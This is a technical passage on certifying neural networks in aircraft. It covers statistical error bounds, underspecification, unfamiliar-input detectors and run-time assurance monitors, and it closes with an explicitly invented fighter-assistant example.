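For 10,000 tests, ε is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many tests. If a runway detector gets 100 of 10,000 images wrong, its measured error rate is 1%, and engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2.4%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider margin than necessary when errors are rare, and an exact calculation gives a range of about 0.8% to 1.2%.

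The size of the network does not appear in the formula, so the guarantee is equally good for a network of any size. But the developers have to finalize the network before they see the test results. If they try 1,000 finished networks on the same 10,000 images and keep the best, the margin has to hold for all 1,000 at once, so the 40 in the formula becomes 40,000 and the margin grows to 2.3 points. If they retrain the network in response to its errors on the test images, as the developers of the airport-sign reader did, even the wider margin no longer applies.

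### Showing that errors are very rare

When a network makes no errors in n tests, the 95% upper limit on p, its probability of error on each input, is about 3/n. If p were higher, the chance of n correct answers in a row, (1 − p)ⁿ, would be below 5%. The last column of the table assumes that a camera takes six images per second and that each image is an independent test.

| Error rate to rule out | Tests without an error | Time at six images per second |
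|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 14 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 58 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 16 years |

A single error raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Greater confidence requires more tests. Littlewood calculates that showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 tests without a failure.

These rates are per image. At six images per second, an error rate of 1 in 100,000 means one error every 4.6 hours on average. Safety requirements usually apply to an hour or a whole flight, so the limit per input is much lower. Butler and Finelli give the example of a flight control program that processes ten inputs per second and may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. The program handles 360,000 inputs on that flight, so the limit for each input is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

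A program that only just met this requirement would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before it failed. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli also considered shortening the test by fixing bugs as they appear and projecting the improvement into the future. For one experimental program, they estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take 340,000 years.

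Authorities don't certify conventional flight software by statistical testing either. According to DO-178B, as quoted by Littlewood, methods for estimating the probability of remaining software errors "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the level required, so the standard sets no numerical limits for such errors. Other industries give statistical testing a larger role. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends it for validation at its top integrity level, while acknowledging how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

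Littlewood is not satisfied with the aviation approach. Good development practice is surely necessary, but Littlewood finds no evidence that it is enough to achieve a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. Littlewood does accept that the service records of recent civil aircraft have borne out the safety claims engineers made before the aircraft flew.

Critics who insist that a neural network pass three billion tests are asking for evidence that makers of conventional software don't provide. This reply is fair but incomplete, because reviewers can also read the design of conventional software, whereas they have little besides test results by which to judge an image network.

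### When the tests do not match the flights

Successive images from a camera are rarely independent. Suppose a test set of 10,000 images comes from 100 approaches, with 100 images each. If the network gets either all the images from an approach right or all of them wrong, the set counts as only 100 independent tests, and the margin is 13.6 percentage points instead of 1.4. Gariel and colleagues recommend that the certification images come from an independent party, or at least from different flights than the development images. This prevents leaks between the two sets, but engineers still have to count flights rather than images when they calculate the margin.

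Dependence between images matters in service too. Aircraft systems often combine successive outputs in a tracking filter, so that one wrong output does little harm. Suppose a traffic detector misses another aircraft in 1% of images, and the tracker loses it only after three misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the aircraft in any given three successive images is 0.01³, or one in a million. If a miss in one image makes a miss in the next 90% likely, the chance is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about one in 120.

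Cima and colleagues describe two kinds of error. An error may be an isolated glitch that disappears when a few pixels change, so the next image will probably be fine. It may also occur because the network had little training data for the conditions the aircraft is in, and then a whole series of images can go wrong. Cima and colleagues recommend measuring the average error separately for different operating conditions, because a good overall average can hide conditions in which the network performs poorly.

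For example, suppose that 100 of the 10,000 test images show rain at dusk:

| Conditions | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain at dusk | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Everything else | 9,900 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

The overall error rate of 1% is correct for an operator that meets rain at dusk in 1% of its images. For an operator that meets it in 20%, the same network, with the same error rates of 50% in rain at dusk and 0.5% elsewhere, has an expected overall rate of 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.5%, or 10.4%. Littlewood makes the same point about ordinary software, that its reliability always depends on where people use it.

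The simple formula works only if rare conditions are also rare in the test set, but then there are too few images to measure their error rates well. With only 100 images, the margin for rain at dusk is 13.6 points. Separate error rates also solve this problem, because engineers can collect extra images of rare conditions and then weight each condition's error rate by how often they expect that condition in service. The calculation fails if conditions arise that nobody measured, perhaps because an airport installs a new type of light or a maintenance team fits a different camera.

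Littlewood's cautious advice for conventional software is to treat a program as new after every fix and count only the failure-free tests since then. A neural network should be treated the same way after retraining.

### Guarantees from the training data

Collecting millions of new test images is expensive, so researchers have tried to derive guarantees from the data developers used for training. EASA asks applicants for "quantifiable generalisation bounds" in objective LM-04. Such a bound is an upper limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between the error rates during development and in service.

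The difficulty is that training picks the network to suit the data. With 1,000 candidates, it was enough to widen the margin slightly, but training chooses among an enormous number of possible networks. Statistical learning theory measures this freedom by the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that networks of a given design could sort into two classes in every possible way. EASA's concept paper gives a bound on the gap for N training examples and a chance δ of being wrong:

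gap < √((d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N).

If d and N are both one million and δ is 0.05, the limit on the gap is 0.83. The bound therefore allows a network with no training errors to be wrong 83% of the time in service. To reduce the limit to one percentage point, the developers would need about 124 billion examples. Real networks usually do far better than such bounds suggest, but an applicant can't use that as a guarantee.

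EASA accepts that for large models these bounds are often too large to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. In the meantime, it allows applicants to calculate bounds from a separate test set, for example with Hoeffding's inequality, though it acknowledges that this takes a lot of test data. Under objective LM-14, applicants then have to verify their expected bounds against the test data.

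EASA commissioned the MLEAP research project partly to find better methods. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. They tried several kinds of bound on small examples and then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in images of aircraft, and avoiding collisions. *MLEAP*, the project's 2024 summary by Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, reports precise bounds for moderately sized networks but inconclusive ones for deep networks. For some measures based on the size of the weights, better values even went with worse generalisation.

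These results suggest that training-data bounds could help with small networks, such as one for collision avoidance. For the deep networks that interpret camera images, a large and independent test set is still better evidence. Belkacem and colleagues also warn against relying on one number. A developer who reports 95% accuracy still has to find out where the network fails the other 5% of the time.

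### Equally accurate networks that disagree

In a well-known machine learning story, which Cima and colleagues call folklore, a network was supposed to detect tanks in photographs. The photographs with tanks were taken at one time of day and those without at another, and the network learned to recognise the time of day instead.

Suppose a team trains two networks on a collection of photographs in which every tank, and nothing else, was photographed in morning light. One network learns to recognise tanks and the other learns to recognise morning light. Both score 100% on test photographs from the same collection, and no amount of testing on that collection will distinguish them, but a photograph of a tank in the afternoon will. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that several different functions fit the training data and get the same test score, so neither shows which one the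 network has learned.

The problem also occurs in less contrived cases. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained networks identically except for the random seed. The networks scored almost equally on ordinary test data but differed on stress tests, such as artificially degraded photographs.

This is consistent with Hoeffding's inequality, which covers only the error rate on photographs like those in the collection. Both tank networks have a low error rate on such photographs. For certification, this means developers cannot safely choose between two networks by comparing overall accuracy. They need tests on inputs that do not share the coincidences in the training data, such as photographs of tanks in the afternoon and empty fields in the morning.

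Cima and colleagues describe a network meant to find aircraft that identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included Robinson R66 helicopters, whose rotors sit on a triangular part that resembles a cone. Methods that highlight which parts of an image influenced the output can help developers find such shortcuts. These methods work best when someone already suspects a problem, and Cima and colleagues caution that applying them blindly can create false confidence.

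### The FAA's six characteristics

Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics of a trained network that the FAA has described in meetings with industry. The last column gives examples of evidence an applicant might offer for each.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data | Comparison with the labelled data |
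| Behaviour | What the network outputs inside and outside its operational design domain | Tests on both sides of the limits |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the network is in use | Error rate on a new, representative test set |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | A confidence limit, with its assumptions |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | Small-change tests and local proofs |
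| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Counts of examples for each set of conditions |

The FAA expects applicants to turn these characteristics into requirements for their own system and then show that the installed network meets them. This makes it harder to rely on a single accuracy figure. The tank detector that responds to morning light would score well on precision, but an applicant checking data completeness should notice that afternoon photographs are missing.

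The definition of behaviour does not cover unintended outputs inside the operational design domain. It calls the output "intended" for inputs inside the domain and "unintended" for those outside. Yet in the cruise-altitude example, a 0.1% change in weight inside the domain changed the suggested altitude by more than 5,000 feet. Applicants would have to catch such cases through sensitivity or expected error.

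### Setting limits and collecting data

An error rate applies only to the mix of conditions stated in the operational design domain. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, point out that this domain has to include how often each value occurs as well as the permitted range. "Visibility from 1 to 10 kilometres" could describe an airport that is nearly always clear or one that is nearly always hazy. The domain for the network also needs more detail than the one for the whole system, since developers use it to decide which data to collect. Werner and colleagues propose a method for defining it, noting that regulators have not yet said which methods applicants should use.

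The domain can include properties of the image, such as brightness and contrast, as well as the weather and location. Software can check these properties in flight. Cima and colleagues explain why correcting an out-of-range image can backfire. Brightening a very dark image gives it a normal brightness but doesn't restore the detail the camera failed to capture, so the image passes the brightness check while still being unlike the training images.

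People can only set limits on the properties they think of, and they are unlikely to list a condition such as "objects shaped like the base of a rotor".

Data coverage has the same limitation, and the number of combinations of conditions grows quickly. The requirements for the airport-sign reader specified 1,296 combinations. To measure the error rate in each to within 1.4 percentage points, the team would need 10,000 independent images per combination, or about 13 million in total. In practice, developers have to decide which combinations matter most. Belkacem and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the methods they tested could isolate the effect of even some of these factors, and all gave "fuzzy" information that experts had to interpret.

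### Proofs around the test points

Engineers can extend a test result to nearby inputs with proofs about small changes, like those for the ACAS Xu networks. Such a proof shows that a network is locally robust at an input x₀:

class(x) = class(x₀) whenever no value in x differs from x₀ by more than ε.

To cover the whole range of inputs this way, engineers would need regions that overlap or adjoin. Suppose that each input runs from 0 to 1 and each proof covers a range of 0.1 in each input. A network with five inputs would need 10⁵ regions, which is feasible. A network that takes a color image of 512 × 512 pixels would need 10⁷⁸⁶⁴³². Most of those images would look like random noise and never occur in flight, but nobody knows how to describe exactly which ones could.

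Local robustness also doesn't mean the answer is right. A network could classify the traffic cone as a helicopter, and a proof could show that no small change to the image would alter that answer.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Designers can add a detector that raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data (an "out-of-distribution" input), rather than try to anticipate every condition. Cima and colleagues consider a detector essential because the statistical guarantees hold only for familiar conditions.

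Each image contains 786,432 numbers, which makes comparing whole images impractical, so a detector first reduces the image to a few numbers. These could be its brightness and contrast, or the output of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar. If the few numbers are unusual, the image is too, but an unusual image, such as one of a traffic cone on a sunny day, can still have normal brightness and contrast. Cima and colleagues stress that these statistical tests cannot give a definite yes or no.

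A detector therefore has a miss rate and a false-alarm rate, and a designer can usually reduce one only by increasing the other. Suppose that one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that the detector misses 10% of unfamiliar images and raises a false alarm on 1% of familiar ones. In a million images:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar (1,000) | 900 | 100 |
| Familiar (999,000) | 9,990 | 989,010 |

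About 92% of the alarms are false. At six images per second, a false alarm would occur every 17 seconds on average, far too often for a crew to take each one seriously. Requiring several alarms in a row would help if the false alarms don't come in clusters. Designers also need to choose a response that is safe when the alarm is false.

Another kind of check tests whether the network's answer is stable. *DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that makes copies of each input with small random changes, runs the network on every copy and counts how often the class stays the same. If the count is too low, the tool flags the answer for a person to examine. The researchers set the size of the changes and the threshold beforehand, using normal inputs and inputs they had altered to fool the network.

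On small everyday photographs, the method detected altered images very well in some categories. Katz, Levy and colleagues consider those results good enough to meet aerospace requirements. That is hard to accept for the most demanding requirements, because no experiment of practical size can demonstrate a rate of one in a billion. The method also has to run the network many times for each image. Because it looks for instability, it would miss an unfamiliar object that the network classifies wrongly but consistently.

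Designers can also run several networks and raise an alarm when the networks disagree, as in the two-network sign reader. Cima and colleagues expect different networks to behave differently on unfamiliar data, which makes underspecification useful here. Two networks that learned different shortcuts will often disagree when the shortcuts stop working. But they may also fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers tested 27 separately written versions of a conventional program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

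One reason, given by Littlewood, is that some inputs are harder than others for every system. Suppose that, as in the earlier table, rain at dusk makes up 1% of images, and two networks each get half of those images wrong and 0.5% of all others. Each network is wrong on about 1% of images, so independent errors would coincide on about one image in 10,000. But even if their errors are unrelated within each set of conditions, both will be wrong on 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.005², or about 25 images in 10,000. No alarm will sound for any of these images on which both networks make the same wrong choice.

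Any safety argument that relies on a detector needs a measured miss rate, which engineers can estimate with the same statistical methods they use for the network itself. If a detector catches all of 300 independent images of snow, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of images like those. The result doesn't apply to traffic cones, and developers can't measure the miss rate for a kind of unfamiliar input they never thought to collect.

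## Monitors and fallbacks, worked through on a fighter's AI assistant

Designers can limit the harm from an unfamiliar input even when they can't tell that the network has received one. Run-time assurance pairs the network with simpler software that engineers can verify in the usual way. This software monitors the aircraft and takes control from the network before the aircraft exceeds its safe limits.

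### An untrusted function and a trusted monitor

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), a standard also known as F3269, sets out the design for uncrewed aircraft and notes that it may suit crewed ones too. The design has five parts:

- The complex function is the part that nobody has assured to aviation standards, such as a neural network.
- The input manager checks the sensor data. It might reject a compass heading above 360 degrees, or compare independent measurements to see whether they are consistent.
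- The safety monitor compares the network's output, or the aircraft's behaviour, with a set threshold.
- The recovery function is a simple fallback, such as levelling the wings and climbing.
- The switch passes on either the network's output or the fallback's, as the monitor directs.

Suppose an aircraft must never descend below 500 feet. The monitor might switch to the fallback at 900 feet, which leaves room to stop the descent. Once the aircraft is safely higher, the monitor can return control to the network. If the aircraft sinks below 500 feet anyway, the run-time assurance has failed.

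Every part except the complex function must meet the assurance level set by the safety assessment. If an error by the network could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and fallback would normally have to meet level A. The design therefore moves the hardest assurance work from the network to software that engineers can trace and test.

ASTM lists "nondeterministic or unexpected behavior" among the hazards that the design can mitigate. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain why: the safety guarantee does not depend on what kind of controller the monitor supervises. Let S be the set of aircraft states from which the fallback can keep the aircraft within its limits indefinitely. The monitor accepts the network's output y only if y would leave the aircraft in S, and otherwise it uses the fallback. So

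if the aircraft is in S now, it will be in S at the next step, for every possible y.

Because this holds for every y, it doesn't matter how the network arrived at y. The network may have drawn y at random, rounded it differently on a new chip, or computed it from weights that nobody can explain. It may also be wrong about an untested image. If y arrives late, the switch uses the fallback. Engineers can replace the network without verifying the monitor again.

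However, the network must not be able to interfere with the monitor. If the two share a processor, designers have to partition its time and memory. They also have to consider shared sensors, because a false altitude reading could cause errors in both the network and the monitor.

### When a monitor can work

The guarantee holds only if the monitor can measure how close the aircraft is to danger and react in time, and the fallback can then recover the aircraft.

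Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the problem of recovery with two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart. A wingman slightly more than 30 metres from the leader obeys the rule, but if it is closing too fast, no manoeuvre can prevent a violation. The monitor therefore has to act at a greater distance. If v is the closing speed, t the delay before the fallback takes effect, and a the rate at which the fallback can reduce the closing speed, the monitor must act while the distance is still at least

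30 + vt + v²/(2a).

For a closing speed of 40 metres per second, a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 20 metres per second squared, this is 30 + 20 + 40 = 90 metres. An extra second of delay would raise it to 130 metres. ASTM therefore requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

The design protects the aircraft only when the monitor and the fallback both work. If the monitor needs a data link to locate the wingman, and the fallback turn works only above a certain speed, the design protects the aircraft only when the link is up and the aircraft is above that speed. The calculation of S can also be wrong if the aircraft turns or climbs less well than the model predicts. Designers add margins for such differences, but wider margins make the monitor intervene when there is no danger.

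### A monitor for pilots

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014. In its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the untrusted function is the pilot. The system compares a possible recovery path with a terrain map. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground, as the instructor radioed for the third time to pull up. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots on its page *Auto GCAS*. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*,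 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and the system can prevent 98% of these.

The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". Hobbs and colleagues explain that this order mattered because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot predicted that a single unnecessary pull-up would make most pilots switch it off. To find out what counts as unnecessary, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Engineers used the results to decide that the automatic recovery should start no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

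This is strong evidence that a monitor can work in a fighter, but F-16 pilots rarely fly towards the ground by mistake. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of dangerous dives. If the pilot causes one dangerous dive in 100,000 flight hours, the aircraft will crash about once in five million hours. If a network causes one every 100 hours, the aircraft will crash about once in 5,000 hours. Unless the monitor is perfect, safety still depends on the quality of the network. ASTM therefore warns designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for a good design.

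Engineers have also used such monitors with neural networks. In a demonstration Cofer describes, a network planned how a test aircraft should avoid an intruder. Run-time assurance software compared the network's plan and a backup plan with the intruder's predicted path, then selected one of the plans. The team also ran the demonstration with a deliberately defective network, but Cofer doesn't report how often the monitor chose correctly. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the idea to an aircraft that taxis itself. Several monitors, which use different sensors, can make the aircraft slow down or stop. Stopping is an unusually good fallback that isn't available in flight.

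Run-time assurance also adds cost and more parts that can fail. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller could do the whole job.

### The GE study of a level A runway system

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) attempted a safety argument for a network whose failure could be catastrophic. Their hypothetical system keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. They work for GE companies, and the FAA sponsored the study but does not treat it as policy.

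The system has cameras on the aircraft's nose and both wings. Each camera feeds its own input filter and neural network. The filter blocks images unlike the training data, and the network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. A flight management system combines the three sets of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. In one version a pilot can override the autopilot, and in the other nobody supervises it.

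The study bases its argument on the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative for software that existing standards don't suit. An applicant has to show that a product has all three:

| Property | What the applicant must show | How the GE study argues it for a network |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written requirements correctly and completely capture what people want the product to do | The requirements are complete and verifiable, and the training data suit the foreseeable operating conditions |
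| Correctness | The product meets those requirements in foreseeable operating conditions | Engineers test the trained network, and then its installed version, on data kept separate from development |
| Innocuity | Any part that the requirements did not call for has no unacceptable effect | Engineers identify every way the network could contribute to a hazard, and a requirement deals with each one |

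Innocuity, like traceability, addresses the concern that the software might contain behaviour nobody asked for. Reviewers can't divide a network into wanted and unwanted parts, so the study starts from the possible harm. An ordinary wrong answer counts as a failure condition if it could contribute to a hazard, even though everyone expects a network to give some wrong answers. If requirements on the network cannot prevent the harm, a requirement on the equipment that receives its output may.

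For this reason, Paul and colleagues require the flight management system to announce a failure when all three sets of estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. They offer this as a simple illustration, and it leaves several gaps:

- If two networks make the same mistake, they agree with each other and there is no announcement.
- If each cycle takes one image at six images per second, ten cycles last 1.7 seconds. An aircraft rolling at 60 metres per second travels 100 metres in that time.
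- An announcement doesn't steer the aircraft. The study classifies the loss of steering as catastrophic, just like incorrect steering, so the system would still need a fallback, especially in the version without a pilot.

The example network is also far from ready for level A. Its developers trained it on 179,327 simulated images of a single runway, all from a camera on the right wing, and shrank each image to 8 × 16 pixels. Its mean squared error on test images was 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in other conditions. Three copies of this network would probably all be less accurate at night, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that their output was correct.

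The study does not prove that any network has the three properties. Each argument rests on premises that an applicant would have to support with evidence. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove that engineers have identified every failure condition. They also leave open how to define an unfamiliar image for the filter, how to estimate a network's failure probability, and how to detect its failures in flight. Engineers already face largely the same problems with statistical testing and detectors. Applicants can use the Overarching Properties to present evidence on these problems, but that evidence is no easier to obtain.

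Applicants can't simply copy an assurance argument from one system to another. In *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification*, Späth, Varchev and colleagues (2025) built such arguments for three machine-learning systems and found that the strategies depended on the technology and its use.

### Combat aircraft

Military efforts to update certification rules lag behind civil ones, according to *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (Capdevila Llompart, 2023), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich. Military systems must also handle evasive manoeuvres, target identification and weapons. The thesis uses a less contentious example, a camera system that guides air-to-air refuelling, where engineers can measure the correct answer, such as the distance to the other aircraft's fuel intake. They often can't do this for combat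 advice.

The US Air Force is testing collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. When one of them, the YFQ-44A, made its first test flight, its maker emphasised its semi-autonomous piloting (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*). A year later, an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit for the first time, giving it "high-level directives" instead of flying it by hand (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). F-22s will be the first Air Force aircraft to direct these drones from the air (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*). In November, Stassis reported that Shield AI's Hivemind software had flown such aircraft in formation and carried out tactics against opponents beyond visual range (2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft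 fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

These flights show that the software can perform the manoeuvres, but they provide little evidence of how often it fails. Even 30 flights without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10% per flight.

### An illustrative fighter assistant

The assistant described here is invented, as are all its test results. It helps a fighter pilot who commands two uncrewed wingmen, and it has three functions:

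- A threat classifier, which is a frozen network, identifies the source of each radar signal, such as a missile battery or an airliner.
- A manoeuvre adviser, also a frozen network, suggests a heading, altitude and rate of turn. It has 200 milliseconds to do so.
- A summariser, which is a language model, writes about 40 words on the situation every ten seconds.

Engineers run the diagnostic tests described earlier on each function:

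| Test | Threat classifier | Manoeuvre adviser | Summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same input, 3,000 runs | Same bits every time | Same bits every time | 2,140 different texts |
| Same input, 3,000 runs, sampling off | Does not sample | Does not sample | Same text every time |
| Same input, heavy load | Same bits, on time | Same bits, but up to 260 ms | Same text with sampling off, on time |
| Slightly different input | A 0.5% change in pulse spacing turns "missile battery" into "airliner" | Heading changes by 2 degrees | With sampling off, moving one contact by 1 km removes a warning about a wingman's fuel |

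### The threat classifier

The classifier is deterministic in the narrow sense that the same input always produces the same output, but it can still make errors on inputs that nobody tested. Engineers can measure the error rate separately for each type of radar and add a detector that changes the answer to "unknown" when a signal looks unfamiliar. A conventional list of known radars can serve as an independent check, but it won't contain a radar that the enemy has kept secret.

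Engineers in civil aviation can estimate how often each set of conditions will occur, but in combat an opponent can choose the conditions, perhaps by switching to a radar mode that the classifier often misidentifies. The overall error rate would then rise, as it did for the operator that met more rain at dusk, so the test score would no longer describe the classifier's performance.

A safe fallback is also hard to find. If the assistant treats all doubtful signals as hostile, the pilot might attack an airliner. If it treats them all as harmless, the pilot might fly into range of a missile battery. Reporting "unknown" avoids both errors but leaves the pilot to identify the signal without help.

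### The manoeuvre adviser

The adviser always gives the same answer to the same input, but under heavy load it can miss its deadline by 60 milliseconds. Designers can reserve processor time for it and verify an upper limit on its execution time. A watchdog timer can also discard late advice, so the pilot doesn't act on a suggestion for a situation that has already changed.

A monitor can then check whether the advice is safe to fly. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, Dunlap, Rowanhill and colleagues (2022) studied a similar arrangement, in which a neural network flies an aircraft in formation while run-time assurance prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area.

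To enforce a minimum altitude, the monitor has to know how much height a recovery needs. Suppose the fighter is diving at an angle γ, with a speed V and a rate of descent V sin γ. It takes t seconds to start the recovery and level the wings, then pulls up at n times the force of gravity. At constant speed, a cautious estimate of the height it needs above the ground is

minimum altitude + t × V sin γ + V² × (1 − cos γ) / (g × (n − 1)).

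For a minimum altitude of 150 metres, a speed of 200 metres per second, a 30-degree dive, a delay of 1.5 seconds and a 5 g pull-up, the required height is 150 + 150 + 137 = 437 metres. The monitor rejects any suggestion that would leave the fighter with less than this height plus a margin for sensor errors. If the pilot gets that low anyway, an automatic recovery system like Auto GCAS takes over. The monitor can enforce a minimum distance from the wingmen in a similar way if it has reliable measurements of their positions.

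Suppose the adviser suggests a level left turn at 5,000 metres. The turn stays within every altitude and separation limit, so the monitor accepts it. But the turn points the fighter's radar away from an enemy aircraft that is about to fire. A rule against ever turning away would prevent this mistake, but it would also block a retreat that might save the pilot.

Bad tactical advice meets none of the three conditions for run-time assurance. No sensor measures what the enemy intends to do. The mistake may become apparent only when a missile is close, and by then it may be too late for any manoeuvre to save the aircraft. Designers can still write some useful rules without a complete theory of tactics, such as "keep enough fuel to return to base", because the aircraft can measure its fuel and calculate how much it needs.

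"Stay out of range of missile batteries" is harder to monitor because the monitor needs the batteries' locations. If those come from the threat classifier, a trusted monitor is relying on an untrusted network, which in the example above mistook a missile battery for an airliner. ASTM's design allows this only if the input manager can validate the data first.

### The summariser

The summariser is the only function that makes random draws, and the repeated test shows this immediately. With greedy decoding on a dedicated computer, it gives the same text for the same data. But it may then fail to mention that a wingman is low on fuel every time a particular situation occurs, as the last row of the table shows.

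Designers can use conventional software instead of the language model to display the most important facts, such as each wingman's fuel and the number of hostile contacts, directly from the aircraft's data. A monitor can compare any number in the model's text with the same data and, if they differ, replace the summary with a plain list. The list is less convenient, but it is a good fallback because it doesn't introduce a new way to mislead the pilot.

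The model's judgment about what matters remains unchecked. A summary might read "Main threat is the pair to the north" when a single aircraft to the east is more dangerous. Every number in it could be correct, so a monitor that compares numbers would accept it. To catch the mistake, the monitor would have to assess the threats itself, which would make the language model unnecessary.

### The pilot as the last check

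The pilot's review of all the advice is a weak reason for certifying the system to a lower level, because a pilot who needs the summariser is unlikely to have time to check every summary. A pilot who reads 250 words a minute needs almost ten seconds to read a 40-word summary. By then the next one has arrived, which leaves no time to compare the first with the radar display.

The pilot is also flying the aircraft. Lockheed Martin says that modern air combat can "overload" a pilot, who may then fixate on a target. This was one reason for building Auto GCAS, which protects pilots who haven't noticed that they are approaching the ground. Checking an untraceable threat assessment is much harder than checking whether the ground is getting closer.

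ASTM allows a person to act as the complex function or the recovery function, but defines the safety monitor as an assured function. In its ground-collision example, the pilot is the unassured function. If pilot review were the only safeguard on the fighter's assistant, the pilot would be an unassured monitor of an unassured assistant.

Pilots would still catch some errors, and this could count in a safety argument if an air force measured how often they do so in realistic conditions. Even a good result would be less reassuring, though, because the pilot receives so many summaries. At one every ten seconds, that is 360 an hour. If 1% contain a serious error and the pilot catches 80% of those, about two serious errors would get past the pilot every three hours.
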